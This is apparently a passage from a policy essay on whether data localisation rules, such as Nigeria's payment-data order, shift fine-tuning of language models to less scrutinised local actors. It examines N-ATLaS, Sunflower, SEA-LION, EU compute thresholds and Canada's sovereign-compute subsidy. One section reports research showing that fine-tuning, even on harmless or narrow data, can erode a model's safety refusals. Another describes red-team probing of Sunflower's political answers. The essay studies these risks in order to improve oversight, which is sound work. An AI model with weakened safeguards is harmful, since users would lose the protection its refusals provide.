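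A breakdown by language would be easier to produce, because developers often sort their data by language anyway. The labels contain errors, as Meta's and OpenAI's speech collections show, but an approximate figure would still give a community reason to ask questions. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026) compares data disclosures to nutrition labels and argues that current policies take too little account of research on which disclosures work. Figures by language have already had some effect. After OpenAI published them for Whisper, Te Hiku's team challenged the company's use of Māori recordings. The GPT-6 Astra summary gives no figure for any language.

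## Who fine-tunes models when data must stay in the country

A localisation law can affect who trains a model as well as where the data sits. If a bank's records may not leave the country, a foreign laboratory cannot fine-tune a model on them abroad, and the bank may hire a local contractor that few people have heard of. This is the reasoning behind the claim that residency rules move fine-tuning to actors who answer to fewer people. It has four steps:

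1. Residency rules stop customers from using the fine-tuning services that large laboratories run abroad.
2. Customers turn to local hosts and open-weight models instead.
3. Developers who fine-tune those models have fewer legal duties and publish less.
4. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, so the lack of scrutiny matters.

Fine-tuning can weaken safeguards in any country, so the case against data localisation depends mostly on whether it changes who fine-tunes models and who oversees that work. Nigeria, Uganda and Singapore have each backed a model for local languages, and their developers have described them in some detail.

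### Nigeria's N-ATLaS

In September 2024 the Nigerian government partnered with Awarri, a Lagos start-up, to build an open language model, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria wants an AI that speaks like its people* (2025). The model, N-ATLaS, came out a year later as one text model and four speech recognisers, covering Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba and Nigerian-accented English. Awarri made the text model by fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 on about 392 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

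According to *N-ATLaS-LLM*, the page that accompanies the weights, Awarri built the training text from open datasets, examples it generated from Nigerian news sources such as Punch, and material it translated with Google Translate and OpenAI's models. Nigeria's national model therefore learned partly from the output of two American companies' systems, and some of the text probably passed through their servers abroad.

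The licence describes the training data as either public or "government-approved for use", but neither amounts to consent. A Punch journalist had no chance to refuse on these terms, and a ministry's approval replaces the decision of the writer or speaker. Other Nigerians knowingly contributed data through an online platform called Langeasy.

The only testing Awarri lists is a set of human ratings from 1 to 5. The Hausa version scored 5.00 for usefulness but 1.11 for "bias/fairness". If a high score is good, as it is for the other measures, this is a poor result for a language with tens of millions of speakers. However, it comes from just 140 evaluations. Awarri lists bias among the model's limitations and plans more work on it.

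Anyone may use N-ATLaS for free in a project with up to 1,000 active users a month. Larger projects need a commercial licence from Awarri and the communications ministry. The terms forbid surveillance, discriminatory profiling and military use, and let Awarri and the government withdraw permission from anyone who breaks them. Nigerian law applies, and disputes go to mediation under the justice ministry before they reach a Nigerian court. Meta's licence for the underlying Llama 3 model also applies, and it sends disputes to California courts.

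### Uganda's Sunflower

Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit, released the language model Sunflower in October 2025 in two sizes, with 14 and 32 billion weights. Sunbird built it on Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The permanent secretary of Uganda's Ministry of ICT unveiled Sunflower, according to the ministry's *Uganda launches an Artificial Intelligence (AI) language model*.

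Much of the written material in Ugandan languages is not online. In *Sunflower*, Akera, Ouma and colleagues (2025) describe scanning out-of-print books, textbooks and dictionaries, and collecting proverbs and folklore from community archives. They also transcribed more than 500 hours of talk shows from a partner radio station, Simba FM, using a version of Whisper they had fine-tuned on ten Ugandan languages. The station could agree to the use of its recordings, but guests and callers who agreed to be on the radio had not necessarily agreed to have their words used to train a model.

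Volunteers who spoke many of the languages then tested the model's ability, safety and bias, both in person and through an online campaign called "break the system". Sunbird wrote new training examples to fix the problems they found, but some remained. For example, the model might answer a question in Dopadhola, for which there was little training data, in Acholi, a related language.

The volunteers may not have checked how Sunflower answers political questions. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, asked it such questions in Luganda, three times each. Sunflower's answers described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics and firmly denied that Xi Jinping was a dictator. The group also asked why Ugandan members of parliament, who set their own salaries, earn so much. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen models readily mentioned the public controversy, while Sunflower's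 described the salaries as a reflection of hard work and a way to attract talent.

The answers about China probably came from the base model, while the answer about salaries seems to have come from the fine-tuning. This need not have been deliberate, since official statements may be common in the Luganda text that Sunbird could find. The test was small, but the result matters because Sunbird has a five-year agreement to build translation tools into government services, according to Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact*. One of these services is a development programme for people in the subsistence economy, most of whom do not speak English and have few other places to check an answer.

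Sunflower has a permissive licence with no limit on users, and Sunbird AI also runs it as an online service. In *Sunflower-14B*, Sunbird AI warns against letting the model make medical, legal or financial decisions alone. A 2026 preview, Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, extends the approach to 67 African languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, the three N-ATLaS was built for. A Ugandan organisation now offers a model in those languages, and Nigeria's government has no say over the model's terms.

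### Singapore's SEA-LION

AI Singapore, a state-funded programme, has been developing the SEA-LION model for Southeast Asian languages since 2023. SEA-LION is one of two models in a S$70 million national scheme, according to Tan (2025), *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*.

Singapore's national AI programme has changed its foreign base model several times. TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reports that Alibaba gave technical support for the switch. A version from May 2026 still used Qwen, and four months later AI Singapore released one built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3. Singapore is therefore not tied to one supplier, but each of these versions was built on a foreign model.

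For the September release, AI Singapore trained the smaller of two models on 150 billion tokens, almost 400 times as many as Awarri used. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) lists the languages in the training mix and the weight each received. The list shows that this stage of training included no dedicated Filipino text, but it doesn't show whose Tamil writing was used or whether those writers had agreed. GovInsider's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* reports that AI Singapore publishes datasets on Hugging Face, which a determined person could search.

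Public statements about SEA-LION's safety are inconsistent. On the page for the May version, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, AI Singapore warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and has not been tested against users who try to trick it. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, advertises SEA-LION as safety-tuned in its *National Multimodal LLM Programme*. IMDA may have meant another version, but a hospital choosing a model would want to know which. AI Singapore also offers a separate filter, SEA-Guard, which developers can add themselves.

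In all three countries, the data protection regulator has institutional ties to the model's sponsor. Nigeria's commission is independent by statute but falls under the ministry that started and oversees N-ATLaS. Uganda's data protection office is part of the national IT authority, which answers to the ministry that launched Sunflower. Singapore's regulator is part of IMDA, which helps fund SEA-LION. A regulator can still act against its own parent body, but a Ugandan caller whose voice was used to train Sunflower might reasonably doubt that the office would.

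### Nigeria's data protection act and hosting rules

The Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023 resembles the GDPR. It includes legitimate interests as a legal basis for processing personal data and sets similar conditions for sending that data abroad. It also applies to foreign companies that process data about people in Nigeria. The Nigeria Data Protection Commission can fine the most important data handlers 2 percent of their annual revenue or 10 million naira, whichever is higher.

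The duty to keep data in Nigeria comes from other rules. Telecoms companies must store certain subscriber data in the country, and banks must do the same with the verification number that identifies a customer across all banks, according to Mondaq's *Path to a Digital Economy*. A 2025 national cloud policy sorts government data into four levels. According to Mondaq's *Regulatory Localisation and Digital Infrastructure*, classified data must stay in Nigeria, highly sensitive data must stay too, with narrow exceptions, and the two lower levels may go abroad, one of them only with legal safeguards.

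On 17 August 2026 the government released another policy, replacing one from 2019. *Nigeria's National Digital Cloud Policy* (2026), by the Nigerian law firm Templars, describes a residency rule that covers only "sovereign data". This includes data that federal bodies generate and some data that companies generate under federal regulation or licences. The sovereignty provisions were still awaiting the president's approval when Templars wrote about them. If "data" included model weights, the policy might require the government to host N-ATLaS in Nigeria, since anyone can now download it from Hugging Face, an American company.

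The Central Bank of Nigeria has set the strictest rule. In June 2026 it ordered financial companies to store and manage payment data within the country from 1 January 2027, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Nigerians make more than 14 billion digital transactions a year, and many banks have built their systems on Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds. In late October, two months before the deadline, the central bank said that more than half of the industry was ready, allAfrica reported.

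### Can a foreign laboratory still train on the data?

Suppose a bank in Lagos wants a model that handles complaints about failed payments and has 300 million tokens of past complaints with the transaction records attached. In 2026 it could upload them to a fine-tuning service abroad if it met the data protection act's conditions. From January it will have to process the payment records in Nigeria.

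The large services offer fine-tuning in few places. In 2025 Microsoft guaranteed data location during fine-tuning of OpenAI's models only in a few American and European regions, and Amazon offered fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku only in Oregon. In sub-Saharan Africa, Amazon, Microsoft and Google then had full cloud regions only in South Africa. Providers add regions often, but at the end of October 2026 allAfrica still described compliance with the Nigerian order as giving up reliance on these global platforms. The rule therefore probably blocks hosted fine-tuning on payment data.

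The localisation rule blocks much less than its name suggests. The bank could remove the transaction details and send only the complaint letters abroad, if the central bank accepted that the letters were not payment data. Hospitals, shops and universities in Nigeria have no general duty to keep their records at home. Chambers' *Data Localisation in Nigeria* observes that people often confuse localisation with residency, so some of these organisations may think they have such a duty and might refuse foreign services that the law allows them to use.

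A foreign laboratory can also bring its model to the data. HTX, Singapore's public safety technology agency, worked with the French company Mistral AI on a model that Giam (2026), in *Meet Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium*, calls the agency's "most advanced sovereign AI model". Since 2025, Google has sold a version of Gemini that runs in customers' own data centres. A Nigerian bank might get a similar arrangement, but it would have less bargaining power than a government and would probably pay more than it would for a shared service. Under China's draft export controls, Chinese companies would need a licence to install their most restricted models this way.

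### Local hosts and open-weight models

N-ATLaS, Sunflower and SEA-LION all started from open-weight models, but localisation rules do not explain why. Awarri began work on N-ATLaS in 2024, before the cloud policies and the central bank's order, and most of its sources were public. Singapore, where SEA-LION was developed, has no general localisation rule. Uganda lets companies send personal data abroad with consent or adequate protection, and the books and broadcasts Sunbird used for Sunflower were not secret.

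Developers can also work with African languages from outside Africa. *Lugha-Llama* describes how Princeton University, in New Jersey, continued training a model with 8 billion weights on 10 billion tokens, 25 times as many as N-ATLaS was trained on. Data localisation matters mainly for private records, and institutions that fine-tune on those rarely announce it.

The bank in Lagos would have little trouble fine-tuning a model in Nigeria. Sunbird's longest stage of training for its larger model took about eight hours on eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which is one large server. Renting 64 chip-hours costs a few hundred dollars at most. People who know how to do the work would be scarce, and the bank would probably hire them through a contractor.

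Federal ministries have less choice of host because, under the August policy, they buy cloud services together through Galaxy Backbone, a government-owned company. If a ministry fine-tuned a model on citizens' records there, the state would hold the data, run the servers and own the model. This is more worrying than a small contractor doing the fine-tuning, because a ministry can also use the model to make decisions about the people in the records.

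Cory and Dascoli (2021), of the think tank ITIF, estimated that a one-point rise on a scale of data restrictions lowers a country's trade output by 7 percent over five years. Demirer and colleagues (2024) found that European companies stored 26 percent less data than similar American ones after the GDPR took effect. Neither study shows who trains models, but a third is more relevant. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that when the GDPR took effect, websites dropped some of their outside technology suppliers, the market became more concentrated and Google gained share. A strict rule can therefore favour the biggest supplier, because customers trust it to comply. Nigerian banks might respond to the central bank's order in the same way, by waiting for Microsoft or Amazon to open a local service.

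### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act treats fine-tuners more lightly than large developers. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, including publishing a summary of the training data, only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

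Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out the correction. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, such as Llama 3, this gives:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³. If the bank fine-tunes the model once on its 300 million tokens, it uses:

6 × 8 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

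This is one fifty-thousandth of the original. To cross the threshold, the bank would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, more than 16,000 times what it has. The national-language models are also far below the threshold.

| Model | Original training | Added training | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-ATLaS | 7.2 × 10²³ | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ | 0.003% |
| Sunflower, 32 billion weights | 6.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 0.001% |
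| SEA-LION v4.8, smaller model | 4.5 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 0.6% |

The figures are estimates that assume one pass through the data and about 2.5 characters per token for Sunflower. For SEA-LION, they count only the 3 billion weights the model uses for each token. AI Singapore's final stage of training used 72 chips for 12 hours, which could roughly double its share at most.

If a modifier cannot find out how much computing was used to train the original model, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold of about 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations, which SEA-LION would not reach either. A developer who exceeded the applicable threshold would have to document only the modification. Meta, Alibaba and NVIDIA still have duties for their base models if they offer them in the EU, but those duties do not cover what Awarri or Sunbird added.

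The rule reasonably spares small firms from writing documentation for a minor change, but computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Sunbird used only 3,073 examples to make Sunflower follow instructions, and this tiny amount of training affected almost everything the model did.

Data protection duties apply however much computing is used to train a model. An EU bank that trained on 300 million tokens of complaints would still have to comply with the GDPR, and a Nigerian bank would have to comply with Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023. The EU's AI Act has separate rules for sensitive uses such as credit scoring, which apply regardless of how much training the model received.

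### Do local developers publish less?

The national-language projects have published more about their training data than OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra. Awarri gives the number of examples in each language, Sunbird names the radio station, and AI Singapore also publishes the number of chips and hours. Large laboratories disclose more about safety, since they publish long test reports and government institutes examine their models.

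All three projects had public or charitable funding and wanted other people to use their models, so they had good reasons to publish. The Lagos bank has no such reasons, so it would keep its model private and might not tell customers that it had one.

The bank would publish just as little if it used a hosted service abroad, but the laboratory running the service would usually have screened the training files for misuse and could have closed the account. Using an open-weight model on a server in Lagos gives the bank more confidentiality, but no outside company checks the work. The laboratory's screening, though, would have looked for breaches of its own policy, not for harm to Nigerian customers.

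### What happens to the safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but later training can undo some of that training. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen even when the new data is harmless and nobody intends to weaken the model's refusals. Work in 2025 and 2026 has broadly confirmed this. For example, Betley and colleagues reported that training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

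These effects occur in any country, whether or not the weights are open. A customer of a hosted service can also weaken a model, although the laboratory is more likely to notice. The fourth step of the argument is therefore sound, but it supports testing every fine-tuned model rather than sending the data abroad.

It also assumes that the base model had safeguards in the user's language, but AI Singapore's tests suggest otherwise. The tests measure how well a model recognises unsafe or culturally inappropriate content, and random guessing scores about zero. In Tamil, NVIDIA's larger Nemotron model scored 0 and the SEA-LION model fine-tuned from it scored 65.6. In Burmese the score rose from 0 to 10.2, but it fell by six points in Indonesian and three in Filipino, which the base model handled better. The smaller SEA-LION model still scored 0 in Burmese and Tamil, and in Thai it scored about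 eleven points lower than one of its two reference models.

On this measure, the local version of the larger model is safer for Tamil speakers and slightly worse for Indonesian speakers. The scores measure only how well the models recognise harmful content, so they do not show how either model would respond to a dangerous request.

### Price, language and scarce computing power

Companies may prefer open-weight models for reasons unrelated to residency.

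Price is an obvious reason to fine-tune an open model. According to China Media Project, Qwen's low cost and strong performance made it a practical choice for Sunbird. The same qualities have attracted institutions in Silicon Valley that face no rule requiring data to stay in the country. A bank with millions of customers might also save money by running its own model instead of paying for each answer.

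Language quality may matter more to small communities. Sunbird's chief executive said at the launch that big technology companies would not cover Uganda's languages because they were not economically viable. In Sunbird's own 2025 test, Sunflower had the best translations in 24 of 31 languages, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its lead over Gemini was small for translations into English, and newer models may have closed it. On a test of general knowledge in three African languages, GPT-4o scored 64.8 percent and Sunflower scored 41.7 percent. Sunflower's language quality is a good reason to choose it for translation, but not for questions about science or history.

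Scarce computing power can encourage developers to fine-tune existing models, but it should also push that work abroad, to rented chips, which works against localisation. Adil El Youssefi, who runs Africa Data Centres, says that the continent needs ten times its present capacity, according to allAfrica's *Africa Pushes for Data Sovereignty and Digital Independence* (2026). He sells data centre space, but few people dispute the shortage. A headline in TechEconomy's *NITDA, NDPC* puts the foreign share of Nigeria's data hosting at 90 percent. The shortage helps to explain why Awarri adapted an existing model instead of pretraining its own.

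Governments may also want a model that reflects their view of the world. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) describes how GPT-4 called the ownership of the Dokdo islands disputed between South Korea and Japan. That answer contradicts Seoul's position and encouraged Korean work on national models. Uganda's government might similarly see Sunflower's answer about parliamentary salaries as a strength. This motive is more troubling than the others because it gives the state a reason to prefer a developer it can influence.

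### Answering to local courts

A local developer may be easier to hold to account than a foreign one. If a Hausa speaker finds that N-ATLaS repeats something private about him, he can complain to a commission in Abuja about a company in Lagos, and under the licence, disputes over the model go to Nigerian courts. An inspector can also visit the company's office, whereas South Korea's regulator could not visit Alipay's when it ordered Alipay to destroy a model.

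Nigeria has also enforced its data protection law against foreign companies. In February 2025 its data protection commission ordered Meta to pay $32.8 million, and the two later settled. That July it fined MultiChoice, a South African television company, 766 million naira, partly for sending personal data abroad unlawfully. The commission had leverage because both companies did a lot of business in Nigeria. It would have much less over a foreign developer with no office or customers there.

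A local contractor might have few assets, so a customer could win in court and collect nothing. The contractor might also close and reopen under another name. In the payment example, though, the bank remains responsible for its customers' data whoever trains the model, and the central bank can threaten the bank's licence. This makes finance one of the better sectors for local accountability. Accountability is harder when a contractor works for a ministry, because the ministry is part of the state that would have to investigate.

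### Canada's definition of sovereign computing

Canada encourages local computing with subsidies instead of a localisation law. In November 2026 the government expanded a fund that pays part of AI companies' computing costs. It also defined a sovereign provider as one that is incorporated in Canada, has "ultimate Canadian ownership and decision-making authority", and keeps its computers, data processing and data storage in the country.

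The fund covers up to 80 percent of eligible costs with a sovereign provider and up to 50 percent with the Canadian subsidiary of a foreign company, according to *The Three Branches of Digital Sovereignty* (Geist, 2026). At the maximum rates, a start-up with a $100,000 bill would pay $20,000 with the sovereign provider and $50,000 with the subsidiary. The sovereign provider could therefore charge two and a half times as much as the subsidiary, and the start-up would pay the same.

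Geist, a law professor in Ottawa, thinks the definition works fairly well for reducing dependence on foreign vendors but falls short on data sovereignty, because the data can still be subject to foreign law. Orders under the American Cloud Act depend on whether a company has sufficient links to the United States and control over the records, not on ownership, so a Canadian provider with an American branch could receive one. Geist also notes that the required "decision-making authority" remains undefined.

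The definition could also require providers to have no operations abroad that expose them to foreign orders. That would exclude some of the most capable Canadian companies, which may be why the government left it out.

The conditions also apply only to the company providing the computers. A company could use the higher subsidy to fine-tune a Chinese or American model without having to tell the public about the data or the result. Geist accepts that foreign chips and models are largely unavoidable. Yew and colleagues warn that companies selling "sovereign" clouds and models to governments may end up defining what "sovereign" means. They compare this with the twentieth-century contracts that gave Western oil companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East, but acknowledge that oil companies were buying a resource while AI companies present themselves as supplying one.

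### Evidence that would settle the question

Nigeria's deadline could serve as a natural experiment because the central bank's order will, from January 2027, cover banks and payment companies but not online shops, which can choose from the same models and face the same shortage of chips. If banks switch from hosted services to open-weight models during 2027 and shops do not, the rule probably caused the change. If both switch at the same rate, price or quality is a better explanation.

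The central bank, which has already surveyed companies on whether they are ready, could collect the figures by also asking where they fine-tune models and which base model they use. It should ask before the deadline, because afterwards companies may not remember accurately or want to admit what they sent abroad.

A second test would be possible if a foreign fine-tuning service opened inside Nigeria. Banks that returned to it at a similar price would have left because of the rule, while those that stayed with their own models would have had other reasons. To check the role of language, a bank could give the same Hausa complaints to a hosted model and to its own, and have customers judge the replies without knowing which model wrote them.

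To find out whether people had lost any accountability, researchers would still need to compare complaints about models trained by local contractors with complaints about hosted models, including how many the regulator investigated, how long it took and whether the customer got a remedy. Such complaints will be rare as long as customers do not know who trained the model that rejected their claim. Nigeria's data protection commission could require banks to name the base model and the contractor in their privacy notices, which would add a line of text.
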